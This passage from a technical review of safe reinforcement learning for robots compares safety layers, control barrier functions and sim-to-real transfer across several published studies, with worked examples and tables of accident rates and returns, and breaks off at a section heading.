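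Training makes these errors worse than they look, because the algorithm rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on a mistake in it. If the simulator assumes that the robot in the earlier wall example can brake at 2 m/s², when the wet floor allows only 1.6 m/s², the fastest policy in simulation approaches at 1.0 m/s and brakes at the last possible moment, 0.25 m from the wall. On the real floor, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. A less efficient policy that braked early would have stopped in time. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that, for this reason, transferring a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

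The usual remedy is domain randomisation, or varying the simulator's properties from episode to episode. Seo and colleagues varied friction, the robot's mass and the delay before an action takes effect, among other things. If the braking limit varies between 1.4 and 2.2 m/s² and the robot cannot tell which value applies, it has to start braking 0.36 m from the wall to be safe in every episode. A conservative safety layer imposes the same kind of margin, with the same loss of time. Randomisation also covers only the range that the designer thought of. Since the algorithm maximises average reward, the policy may still collide in the rare episodes with the worst brakes if braking later increases the reward in all the others.

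Average results can also hide accidents after the transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$G_{\text{perf}}=\bigl\lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\bigr\rvert ,$$

the difference between its expected returns in simulation and in reality. If a robot never falls in the simulator but falls in one of 200 real episodes and earns nothing in that one, its return drops by half a percent. By this measure the transfer is nearly perfect, but the robot has a fall that the simulator never produced.

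When a mismatch appears on the hardware, the designer corrects the simulator, retrains the policy from scratch and tests it again. Seo and colleagues describe this cycle as the normal course of development and want fast training because of it. The cycle keeps exploration off the physical robot, although each test of a new policy can still end in an accident. The alternative, letting the robot keep learning on the hardware, brings back the exploration problem that simulation was supposed to remove. A policy that starts out nearly right will have fewer accidents than an untrained one, but simulated training doesn't guarantee that it will have none.

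### A safety layer where nothing can break

Some researchers put a safety layer into the simulator even though a collision there is harmless. They hope the policy will learn the layer's limits and stay within them on the physical robot. They also want to spend less of the training on crashes and tumbling drones.

The layer's calculations can use up the time it saves. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone with a model predictive safety filter. The drone needed only 40 percent as many steps to reach a return of 200 out of a possible 250. But each step took five times as long to compute when the filter was combined with safe starting positions and a penalty for corrections, so training would have taken about twice as long overall. In a more detailed simulator, which was already slow, each step took only about 13 percent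 longer.

A layer for thousands of parallel robots must therefore require very little computation. Two recent methods, CBF-RL and CALOS, achieve this, and both were tested with the layer switched off after training.

### CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a safety layer with an extra term in the reward. The layer uses a control barrier function $h$, here simply the distance to the nearest obstacle. The policy proposes a velocity $v$. With $a=\nabla h$, which points away from the obstacle, the robot executes

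$$v^{\text{safe}}=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } a\cdot v\ge-\alpha h,\\[2pt] v+\dfrac{-\alpha h-a\cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula slows the approach to the obstacle without changing sideways motion. It replaces the optimisation problem that a safety layer would otherwise have to solve at every step. The formula is derived for continuous time, but Yang and colleagues prove that it nearly holds in a simulator with short time steps, where the distance $h$ can fall below zero by at most an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

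The reward term penalises the proposal, whatever the layer then does with it:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=w\Bigl[\min\bigl(a\cdot v+\alpha h,\,0\bigr)+e^{-\lVert v-v^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1\Bigr].$$

Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from an obstacle, $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the policy proposes to drive straight at it at 1 m/s. The layer reduces the speed to 0.4 m/s. With the values Yang and colleagues used in their navigation task, $w=100$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty for this proposal is about 136 points. It would be 14 points for a proposal of 0.5 m/s and zero for 0.4 m/s. Since a step towards the goal at full speed earns only about 20 points, training strongly favours a policy that slows down by itself.

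In the navigation task, a simulated robot crosses a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the policy, with and without each component, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

| Components used in training | Goal-reaching rate, layer on | Goal-reaching rate, layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
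| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither (baseline) | not reported | 51.4% |

When the safety layer was removed, the policy that had trained with the layer alone did worse than the baseline agent, which had never had any protection. Using a layer in the simulator does not by itself teach a robot to be careful, because the unsafe actions the robot proposes have no bad results there.

Nearly all of what the policy learns from the two components comes from the reward term. With the layer off, the policy trained with both components succeeded in only 8 more environments out of 1,000 than the one trained with the reward term alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened to about 4 percentage points (91.7 against 87.6 percent) when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The layer helped more clearly during training, when both versions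 that used it learned faster and avoided violations.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 with 4,096 simulated robots and ran them on the real robot without a safety layer. In one test, they commanded the robot to walk into obstacles, and it located them with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them. In another, it climbed stairs without seeing them. For the stairs, the barrier function was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, because the typical accident is catching a toe on the step. The policy climbed stairs with 0.3 m risers, but a policy trained without the method clipped its feet on them and stumbled. It also climbed several outdoor staircases. These demonstrations didn't include a count of attempts or falls, so there is no accident rate to compare with the simulated results.

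### CALOS

A quadrotor flies sideways by tilting, and at a tilt of 60 degrees only half of its thrust still holds it up. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, built a layer that limits roll and pitch to 60 degrees each. It also requires a measure of tilt error and spin to shrink at a set rate, so that the drone settles quickly after a disturbance. If the policy proposes the torque $\tau_0$, the layer solves

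$$\tau^*=\arg\min_{\tau}\tfrac12\lVert\tau-\tau_0\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\tau\le b ,$$

where the five rows of $A\tau\le b$ are four tilt limits and the settling condition. Torque has three components, so at most three independent limits can be active at once. That leaves 26 combinations, and the exact version, CALOS-QP, checks them all in parallel. CALOS-P uses a faster approximation. Training took about a billion steps on 4,096 simulated drones. A single drone that chose 50 actions a second would have to fly for more than seven months to collect as many.

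The drone had to follow a looping path. Cesareo and colleagues measured its mean lateral error, the average horizontal distance from the path, with the layer on and off. In a separate stress test, they kept the layer on but started the drone far from the path, which they had never done in training, and counted the episodes in which it rolled past 60 degrees.

| Method | Error, layer on | Error, layer off | Episodes past the roll limit, far start | Largest roll |
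|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent (PPO) | no layer | 0.157 m | 4,096 | 117° |
| CALOS-P | 0.062 m | 0.062 m | 4,096 | 72° |
| CALOS-QP | 0.069 m | 0.067 m | 3,069 | 100° |
| Tilt limits only | 0.081 m | not reported | 1,122 | 69° |

The drones trained with CALOS followed the path more than twice as accurately as the baseline agent, and did just as well with the layer off. On a circle they had never practised, their errors without the layer were 0.043 and 0.041 m, compared with 0.165 m for the baseline.

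The accident counts are less favourable. Cesareo and colleagues report 200 episodes in the stress test, which cannot be right if 4,096 of them broke the limit. The true total is probably 4,096, one for each simulated drone. In that case the baseline and CALOS-P broke the limit in every episode, and CALOS-QP in three quarters of them. CALOS-P's violations were still milder, lasting at most three consecutive steps compared with six for the baseline, while some of CALOS-QP's lasted nine. The simpler layer with tilt limits alone broke the limit least often, so the settling condition improved the flying but led to more violations.

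The solver found a torque that satisfied all five conditions at every step, but the drones still rolled too far. This is probably because the layer calculates only one step ahead and its equations don't limit torque, so it can output a correction that the motors are too weak to deliver. From the normal starting position, CALOS-QP had no episodes with a roll violation.

All of these counts come from flights with the layer on. For the flights without it, Cesareo and colleagues report tracking errors but not violations, so their claim that the policy has internalised safe behaviour is based on tracking accuracy. The errors hardly changed when they switched the layer off, so the layer was probably doing very little on these paths by the end of training. The far start would have been a harder test of the policy alone.

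### Taking the layer off

Yang and colleagues leave the layer in the simulator because a humanoid has little computing power to spare, and because its noisy estimates of its own position can make a layer correct the wrong actions. They argue that a policy trained on noisy observations copes with them better.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and advise against removing the layer, even after training with penalties. They trained their drone with and without the layer and tried a range of penalties for corrections and for violations. None of the finished policies left the permitted region with the layer on, but every approach led to violations with it off, though higher penalties made them rarer.

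Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the drone follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted region, so the reward encouraged it to cross the boundary. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, a robot that hits an obstacle also fails to reach its goal, so avoiding obstacles usually helps it earn reward. A policy is more likely to stay within a limit without supervision if breaking it brings no advantage.

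A policy that has stayed within its limits in every test is still not proven safe. The proofs for safety layers apply to the action the robot executes after filtering, so the policy does not inherit the guarantee when it runs without the layer. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes this point about policies that learn from examples. Oh and colleagues keep the layer in place after training for the same reason.

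Testing can replace the proof only where a small accident rate is acceptable. If a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 accident-free trials under the robot's working conditions. The best policy in the navigation task failed in 73 of 1,000 environments without its layer, and in 10 with the layer left on.

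If the designer keeps the layer, it needs a valid model, sufficiently accurate measurements and enough computing power for as long as the robot operates. The policy also has to suit the layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies robots learning a competitive game, calls it critical to use the same layer in training and in operation, because the policy learns to choose strategies that the layer will not interrupt.

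Whether training with the safety layer helps depends on the amount of training data. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a simulated drone learned from examples to fly through narrow mazes. The layer was on in every test flight compared here. With the smallest training set, the drone reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights if it had trained with the layer, and in 60 if it had not. In the case the paper illustrates, the drone trained without the layer stopped at a narrow bend, while the other kept enough forward acceleration to get through. With larger training sets, the drones trained without the layer reached the goal more often.

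## Accidents and goals reached, with and without a safety layer

To measure how much a safety layer reduces task success, researchers train the same robot twice, once with the layer and once without it. Both agents should use the same learning algorithm, settings and number of training steps. Researchers should also tune the baseline, which is the agent without the layer. If they choose the learning rate and other settings to suit the protected agent, the baseline may fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

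The rules for ending an episode also determine how much an accident lowers the return of an agent that receives no explicit penalty. If the robot loses a point per step until it reaches the goal, as the arm beside the person does, a crash that ends the episode early limits its losses. If the robot earns a point per step instead, a crash on the fifth of 100 steps lowers its return from about 63 to about 5 at a discount factor of 0.99, so training strongly favors avoiding crashes.

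Each of the following four studies fails to meet a different one of these conditions, so together they are more informative than any one alone.

### The arm with a stopping path in reserve

Thumm and Althoff trained their six-jointed arm beside the recorded person with and without a safety layer. The policy chooses a new target for the joints about five times a second, and a planner turns each target into a smooth trajectory. Every 4 milliseconds, the layer checks a plan to follow this trajectory for the next 4 milliseconds and then brake to a full stop along the same path.

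To check the plan, the layer computes all the space the person's body could occupy before the arm stops, given the speed limit of 2 m/s and a known measurement error. It encloses the person's body and the arm's links in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because overlaps between capsules are quick to compute. If none of the arm's capsules overlap the person's, the arm executes the next 4 milliseconds of the plan. Otherwise it follows the braking path from the last plan that passed. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, and it can speed up again as soon as a new plan passes.

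Checking this often lets the arm work closer to the person. Under Thumm and Althoff's emergency braking limits, a joint needs about 0.23 s to stop from its top speed of 2 radians per second, and the person's hand can travel 0.45 m in that time. If the layer checked only once per action, it would have to add the 0.2 s until the next check, and the hand could travel about 0.85 m. A slow arm can come much closer, because a joint moving at a quarter of its top speed stops in less than 0.08 s, and the hand can travel only 0.15 m.

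The layer guarantees that the arm stops before the person can touch it, but contact is still possible. Thumm and Althoff therefore distinguish dangerous collisions from safe ones, in which the person touches an arm that has already stopped.

### Random goals, and a person in the way

In one experiment, Thumm and Althoff drew the arm's target at random from all its joint positions. The baseline agent, which had no safety layer, had a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of episodes, or roughly 1,200 times in a 6,000-episode training run, while the agent with the safety layer had none. By the end of training, both agents reached about 65 percent of their goals, though the baseline learned slightly faster.

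About 10 percent of the protected agent's episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped arm. The simulated person follows a recording and cannot step aside, so this might happen less often with a real person. Another 25 percent reached the 100-step limit. Thumm and Althoff found that in most of the unsuccessful episodes, the person was blocking the way to the goal.

Neither agent could therefore have done much better than 65 percent. This makes the equal success rates less impressive than they look, because a difference between the agents may not show up when so many goals are unreachable. The layer also doesn't seem to have turned many collisions into successes. If the baseline reached 65 percent of its goals and collided in 20 percent of episodes, about 15 percent ended in neither success nor collision, compared with 35 percent for the protected agent. In most episodes where the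 layer prevented a collision, the robot probably ended up waiting or making harmless contact.

The other experiment gives a clearer result because the person blocked only the shortest path to the goal. The arm had to go around the person or wait for them to leave. The baseline agent still collided in about a quarter of the later episodes and never learned to reach the goal. It had apparently learned to avoid the person some of the time, but not how to get past them. The protected agent learned to move around the person.

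Thumm and Althoff attribute the improvement to episodes no longer ending early because of collisions. Their learning method may have widened the gap. Both agents used hindsight experience replay, which stores up to four extra copies of each step, each labeled as if the goal had been a position the arm reached later in the episode. This gives the agent examples of success even if it never reaches the real goal. But if an episode ends when the arm hits the person, all the substitute goals lie on the near side of the person, and the agent gets no example of reaching the far side.

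The two agents had the same settings. The collision penalty did not help the baseline, and neither did letting it act 50 or 250 times a second. Thumm and Althoff do not report these runs in detail or say how many random seeds they used. All episodes used the same recording, in which a person walks up to the table and works with a wrench. The recording's position varied by up to 20 cm in each direction and its start time by up to a second. The absence of dangerous collisions follows from the layer's proof and doesn't depend on the number of runs, but the evidence that the layer helps the arm learn is weaker.

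### A car with two different checks

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheel-drive car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five random seeds for every method. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle, and it must not cross the surrounding wall. A violation ends the episode, so the unprotected agent loses the reward it could still have earned.

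The safety layer had two versions, both with the same learned fallback policy. The value check uses a neural network to estimate how safe the situation is and switches to the fallback if the estimate is below a threshold. The rollout check simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the car slows almost to a standstill without an accident.

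With the rollout check, the car had no accidents in either task with any seed. With the value check, it had some, but fewer than with either soft actor-critic or CPO, which ran without a safety layer. The value check relies on a network that sometimes overestimates how safe a situation is, and it cannot detect these errors. The rollout check rejects unsafe actions even if the fallback policy is bad, as long as the simulation is accurate. The car in these experiments was itself simulated, so the check could predict its movements far more accurately than a physical car's.

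In Goal, the protected agents ended with about the same return as soft actor-critic. In Circle, the agent with the rollout check learned substantially faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return, while the agent with the value check only matched soft actor-critic. CPO had a much lower return at the end of the training budget. With further training, it caught up in Goal and reached the level of soft actor-critic in Circle.

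Soft actor-critic is a more useful comparison than CPO because the protected agents used the same algorithm and network size. Oh and colleagues say that model capacity was identical for all methods, but their appendix lists 64 neurons per hidden layer for CPO and 256 for the others. CPO also cannot reuse old experience as soft actor-critic does, and training was limited to 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

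The protected agents had two advantages that the step counts don't include. The networks behind the layer had already trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times the number allotted to the task itself. A designer who reuses the layer can spread this training over many tasks, but for a single task the baseline needed far fewer steps in total. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the value check and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, but they ran CPO exactly as Safety-Gymnasium supplies it.

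### Which correction works best

The car's layer replaces a rejected action with the fallback policy's action. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement with projection and masking. In one task, a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane had to hover at a height of 1 m despite random disturbances. In a simpler task, the agent had to balance a pendulum. All the layers used the same safe set, computed in advance, so differences between them came from the correction alone. The comparison covered five learning algorithms with ten seeds each, counting PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions separately.

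No accidents occurred with any of the safety layers. On the quadrotor, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one gave the highest average return and overrode the policy less often. In test flights after training, replacement changed about 8 percent of the actions, averaged over the five algorithms. Projection changed about 37 percent, probably in part because it leaves the quadrotor at the edge of the safe set. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

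A fixed penalty for each intervention helped on average, but its effect depended on the algorithm. With discrete PPO and projection, the share of changed actions fell from 46 to 2 percent, and the score in the test flights improved from −0.34 to −0.24 (closer to zero is better). The penalty made almost no difference with soft actor-critic and projection, and it made the score slightly worse with TD3 and replacement.

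It mattered more whether PPO learned from the action it proposed or the one the layer executed. When PPO learned from randomly chosen replacements, the layer still changed 82 to 86 percent of PPO's actions after training. When PPO learned from its own proposals, the layer changed only 2 percent of discrete actions and 23 percent of continuous ones. A poor result with a safety layer can therefore come from the way the algorithm records its experience, even if the layer is not too conservative.

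The protected agents are harder to compare with the baselines. In the test flights, the baselines trained with TD3, soft actor-critic and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent. These agents had hardly learned to hover, so outperforming them does not show that a safety layer improves on a competent unprotected agent. The TD3 result is odd, because TD3 had converged faster than the other baselines during training.

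The results were less favourable to the safety layers with discrete PPO, where the unprotected agent learned a competent policy. That agent had no violations in its test flights and scored −0.11. Replacement with a penalty matched this score, and every other layer did worse, with masking at −0.25 and projection between −0.24 and −0.44. The test results don't cover the accidents the unprotected agent had while learning, but they show that a protected agent can end up with a worse policy than an unprotected one that has learned to be safe.

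### A drone with a tuned baseline

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues put more work into the baseline. They trained their simulated drone without a safety layer using four penalties for violations, and with a layer using four penalties for corrections. They used PPO and five seeds for every agent. The drone had to follow a figure-eight for 250 steps and could earn up to one point per step by staying close to the moving reference position.

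The agents protected by the safety filter violated a limit in 0.22 to 0.23 percent of training steps, compared with 67 to 83 percent for the baselines. The protected agents still had some violations because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits, so the filter could exceed them slightly, with a penalty, when it would otherwise have found no solution.

The baselines' violation rates are so high partly because following the figure-eight meant violating the constraints. The path left the permitted region and required speeds above the 2 m/s limit. If the drone swings 2 m to either side along a sine curve and completes the figure in 5 s, it has to cross the centre at about 2.5 m/s, and a drone that followed the path perfectly would have exceeded the speed limit about 40 percent of the time.

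After training, the researchers tested each policy from 100 starting states, with the layer on and with it off. With the layer on, the best protected agent had a return of 214 and the best baseline had 210, each with a standard deviation of about 14, so the protected agent's advantage is small at most. A drone that will operate with the layer on should therefore perform about the same whichever way it was trained. Without the layer, the best baseline reached 229, so the protected drone's return was about 6.5 percent lower than the unrestricted drone's. Much of that loss comes from the limits themselves, since no drone can follow this path exactly without breaking them.

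Protected agents with a low penalty for corrections depended heavily on the safety layer. When the researchers switched it off, the best agent's return dropped from 214 to 31, and the return of the agent with the lowest penalty dropped from 213 to 11. With 10 times the best agent's penalty, the return still averaged 211 without the layer, although it varied much more from flight to flight.

Training with the layer also reduced chattering, the jerky motion that results when a policy's commands would repeatedly cross a limit and the layer blocks them. The best agent trained with the layer changed its motor commands less than half as fast as the baseline with no penalty for violations. But the best baseline, which had a moderate penalty, flew even more smoothly.

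Tuning the baseline also narrowed the difference in learning speed. The 60 percent reduction in steps described earlier was relative to a baseline without a penalty. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the fastest agent of each kind, the protected one reached a return of 200 in about 44 percent fewer steps. It still needed nearly three times as much computing time, because each step took much longer to compute.

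Part of the remaining advantage came from the starting states. The protected agents began every episode in a state from which the filter had found a safe continuation, while the baselines could begin anywhere within the limits, including states from which a violation was already unavoidable. A fairer comparison would have given the baselines safe starting states too, because these alone made learning significantly faster when the researchers tested the parts of their method separately.

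### The results side by side

The table compares accidents, final performance and learning speed in the four studies. "Steps" are simulator steps and do not include the time needed to build the safety layer.

| Study and task | Accidents in training, baseline | Accidents in training, with layer | Final performance | Learning speed in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff, random goals | dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes | none | both reach about 65% of goals | baseline slightly faster |
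| Thumm and Althoff, person in the way | almost every episode, later about 25% | none | only the protected agent learns to reach the goal | baseline never learns the task |
| Oh and colleagues, Goal | more than with either check | none with rollout check, some with value check | about equal return | little difference |
| Oh and colleagues, Circle | most of all the methods | none with rollout check, some with value check | higher return with rollout check | rollout check substantially faster |
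| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor | violations occur | none | depends on algorithm and correction | layer similar or faster |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, drone | 67 to 83% of steps | about 0.2% of steps | return of 214 with layer, 210 for best baseline tested with it | layer 1.8 times faster than fastest baseline |

Only Thumm and Althoff report the share of goals reached. The other studies measure the return, which also depends on how fast or how accurately the robot moves. All the robots in the table learned in simulation.

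### When a layer speeds up learning

The layer made the largest difference where an untrained robot could hardly do its task without first having an accident. In the simplest case, a robot has to make $n$ moves in a row to reach its goal. On each move it has an accident with probability $p$, which sends it back to the start. The average number of moves before it first reaches the goal is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}.$$

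Now add a layer that prevents every accident by stopping the robot for one step whenever it rejects an action. If it rejects a share $q$ of all actions, the robot needs an average of

$$\frac{n}{1-q}$$

steps. Suppose that the layer is so conservative that it rejects half of all actions. The goal is 20 moves away, and one move in 20 causes an accident. The unprotected robot then needs about 36 moves and the protected one needs 40 steps, so the layer slows it down slightly. If the goal is 60 moves away, the unprotected robot needs about 414 moves and the protected one only 120 steps. If the goal is 20 moves away but only one move in 200 causes an accident, the unprotected robot needs about 21 moves, and the layer nearly doubles the time.

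This calculation leaves out most of what makes learning difficult, but it fits the experiments. When the person stood in the way, nearly every early attempt by the unprotected arm ended in a collision, and only the protected arm learned the task. With random goals, many paths did not lead past the person, and the unprotected arm did slightly better. Oh and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference between their two tasks. In Circle, the reward encourages the car to drive fast near a wall, so an unprotected car loses many episodes to crashes. In Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles, so the layer has fewer accidents to prevent.

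A safety layer helps more when rewards are rare. Thumm and Althoff's arm receives the same −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so it can't learn anything about getting there until it has reached the goal or a pretended one. The car in Goal earns a reward whenever it gets closer to its target, so it learns something useful even from an episode that ends in a crash.

A layer can also save training time when accidents do not end the episode. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the baseline drone, which had no layer, continue after a violation because it failed to learn when violations ended the episode. But a drone that has tumbled far off its path may learn little from the remaining steps. Its reward $x$ metres from the reference position is $e^{-2x^2}$, which is 0.14 points at 1 m and 0.0003 at 2 m. Beyond 2 m, the drone gets practically no information about which way to fly. The layer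 probably helped by keeping the drone close enough for the reward to guide it.

### When it slows learning down

If accidents are rare or don't disrupt learning, a safety layer saves little time, but the agent still has to deal with unnecessary stops and misleading corrections. Krasowski and colleagues add that an unprotected agent sometimes learns more about how its surroundings behave, because it also sees what happens after unsafe actions.

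In their benchmark, however, the protected agents earned more than the baselines early in training and then converged about as fast or faster. They suggest it helped that the agents did not have to try the actions the layer ruled out.

Agents without a safety layer can also earn higher returns through behaviour that the layer forbids, as soft actor-critic did against ATACOM on the drone task. On a learning curve that shows only the return, this looks like faster learning. Researchers can distinguish forbidden behaviour from faster learning by testing the baseline with the layer on, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did, or by counting any episode with an accident as a failure.

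The safety layer's extra computation can slow training in a fast simulator, but a physical robot has to wait for each movement to finish anyway. If the layer completes its check during that wait, it adds no time. Thumm and Althoff's check took an average of half a millisecond on a laptop, an eighth of the time available before the next check.

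## Whether building the safety layer causes accidents of its own

The safety layers in the last comparison were active from the first training step, so someone must already have supplied a description of the danger. Oh and colleagues, for example, trained the networks behind their layer in a simulator before their car began its tasks. As the two-worlds example showed, a robot without prior knowledge can't be sure of avoiding accidents. A robot that has no accidents from the first step got its safety knowledge from somewhere else, and obtaining that knowledge may have caused accidents that the final count leaves out.

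### A layer fitted to recorded data

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety layer for systems whose equations nobody has written down, such as a data centre's cooling plant. The layer is meant to prevent any violation throughout learning. It needs a safety signal, which is a measurable quantity such as a temperature that must stay below a limit, and recordings of how actions changed that signal.

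From these recordings, the designer fits a model of what one action does to the signal in one step:

$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a .$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the present signal, $\bar c(s')$ is the signal after the action $a$, and $g(s)$ lists how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action. A small neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the sensitivities can vary from state to state. Within any one state, doubling the action doubles the predicted change. The designer trains the network by minimising the squared prediction error over all recorded steps.

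If the policy proposes $a_{\text{prop}}$ and the signals have limits $C_i$, the layer uses projection, with the fitted model as its check:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^{\top}a\le C_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

This is a quadratic program, which normally takes an iterative solver. Dalal and colleagues avoid the solver by assuming that at most one limit matters at a time. The solution then has the form $a=a_{\text{prop}}-\lambda g$, because the shortest way back to the limit runs along $g$. If the proposal would exceed the limit, the corrected action should land exactly on it, so $\bar c+g^{\top}(a_{\text{prop}}-\lambda g)=C$. Solving for the multiplier $\lambda$ gives

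$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a_{\text{prop}}-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right),\qquad a^{\text{exec}}=a_{\text{prop}}-\lambda\, g(s).$$

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.1 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted signal is 0.95, which is 0.05 above the limit. The multiplier is $0.05/0.01=5$, and the corrected action is $1-5\times0.1=0.5$. The signal then rises by 0.05 to 0.90.

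When there are several limits, the layer calculates a multiplier for each and corrects the action only for the limit with the largest multiplier. This can fail in a corner. Suppose a robot is approaching two walls at right angles, with signals of 0.85 and 0.86, and each component of its action affects only one signal, with a sensitivity of 0.1. If the policy proposes 1 for both components, the multipliers are 5 and 6. The layer corrects the second component to 0.4 but leaves the first at 1, so the first signal rises to 0.95, above its limit. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their experiments. They also suggest treating the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal, which gave similar results in a preliminary test.

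### Four tasks without a violation

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity to follow a jumping target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controlled a spaceship's engines to reach a target, either in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the ship's bow touched a wall.

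The layer's limits were stricter than these boundaries. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer began to correct it outside the range 0.1 to 0.9. In the corridor, which was 1 unit wide, the layer kept a gap of 0.05 from each wall. These gaps leave room for some of the model's errors. If the true sensitivity in the example above were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the signal would reach 0.925, which is over the layer's limit but still well below 1.

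The learning algorithm was DDPG, whose policy gives one fixed action per state. After each training episode, the researchers ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation, in any task or with any seed. Researchers usually switch off DDPG's exploration noise for evaluation, so these counts are weaker evidence about violations during training.

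The layer also helped the agents learn. In the ball tasks, the protected agents learned much faster and earned the highest return. In the spaceship tasks, only the protected agents learned at all. The ship earned points (1,000) only at the target, so an unprotected ship that kept hitting walls rarely received a reward.

For comparison, Dalal and colleagues tried penalties for coming close to a boundary. They set the penalty at 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, and tested six widths for the penalised zone, from 0.08 to 0.23. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error. Penalties improved the ball's return, but the spaceship just accumulated large negative scores.

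### A thousand random episodes

Dalal and colleagues fit the model using 1,000 episodes of purely random actions for each task. Each episode ended at the time limit or when the agent violated a constraint. The paper doesn't report how many ended in a violation, and its results with the safety layer don't include these violations. The agent with the safety layer had no accidents in its evaluation episodes partly because an agent without it had already explored the same surroundings at random.

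Dalal and colleagues defend this with the example of the data centre. The operator can give the algorithm a lower temperature limit than the one that matters. When the plant reaches the lower limit, a cautious standard controller takes over until the temperature is well within its range again. A random episode that ends at the lower limit corresponds to such a takeover, which reduces efficiency somewhat but does no damage.

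That works for a data centre if temperatures change slowly and the standard controller is reliable. A robot needs a backup that can prevent the accident from any state that random actions might lead to. In the spaceship tasks, an episode ended only when the ship touched a wall, which is too late for a backup. To hand over control earlier, the designer would have to know the ship's stopping distance at each speed. That knowledge already defines a safe set, so the designer would hardly need the fitted model.

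Dalal and colleagues had in mind training the layer on logs from normal operation, which would make the random trials unnecessary. They used random actions to show that the method works without knowing what policy produced the data. However, one of their findings suggests that such logs may be a poor substitute. When they repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the layer worked less well. They concluded that the data need to be exploratory. An experienced operator probably slows down near every limit, so the logs may contain few examples of the actions the layer most needs to evaluate.

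### The same layer on a harder task

Later tests by other researchers were less successful. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, fitted the layer to a million random steps and combined it with soft actor-critic. They used a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot has to push a box to a goal without touching obstacles. A million steps is about 1,000 full episodes, roughly as many as the layer was fitted to in the original experiments. It did not beat their own method on either reward or cost. They attribute this to the difficulty of training an accurate model of the cost.

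This was a single task, and the researchers who ran it were proposing a competing method. In that method, the learning agent only chooses a nearby point for the robot to go to. A planner then finds a path around the obstacles, and a separate controller follows it. In testing, the final policy reached the goal in 84 percent of episodes and committed no violations. Some violations occurred during training, because the researchers used a fixed weight for safety in the planner to save computing time and encourage exploration.

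The competing method also needs prior knowledge, but obtaining it is less dangerous. The planner receives noisy measurements of obstacle positions, and the robot knows which objects it may touch. The controller learned to follow a path in a space with nothing to hit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues start their method's learning curve at 1 million steps instead of zero to account for this earlier training.

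*Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) also tested the layer by Dalal and colleagues on Safety Gym tasks, this time with PPO. The layer did not reduce violations during training. The paper gives two reasons. The linear prediction becomes inaccurate when the robot's movements are strongly nonlinear, and there may be no action that can improve the safety signal in a single step.

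The robot driving at a wall illustrates the second problem. At 1.0 m/s, it gets 10 cm closer in the next tenth of a second if it coasts and 9 cm closer if it brakes fully. If the signal is the distance to the wall, every available action reduces it. The linear model also has no term for momentum, so it predicts no change when the action is zero. This works for a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly, but not for a spaceship, which keeps drifting with its engines off. The gap of 0.05 was apparently enough to cover this error in the spaceship tasks. For a robot that brakes at 2 m/s², a gap of 5 cm is enough only at speeds below about 0.45 m/s.

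### Testing actions in a simulator

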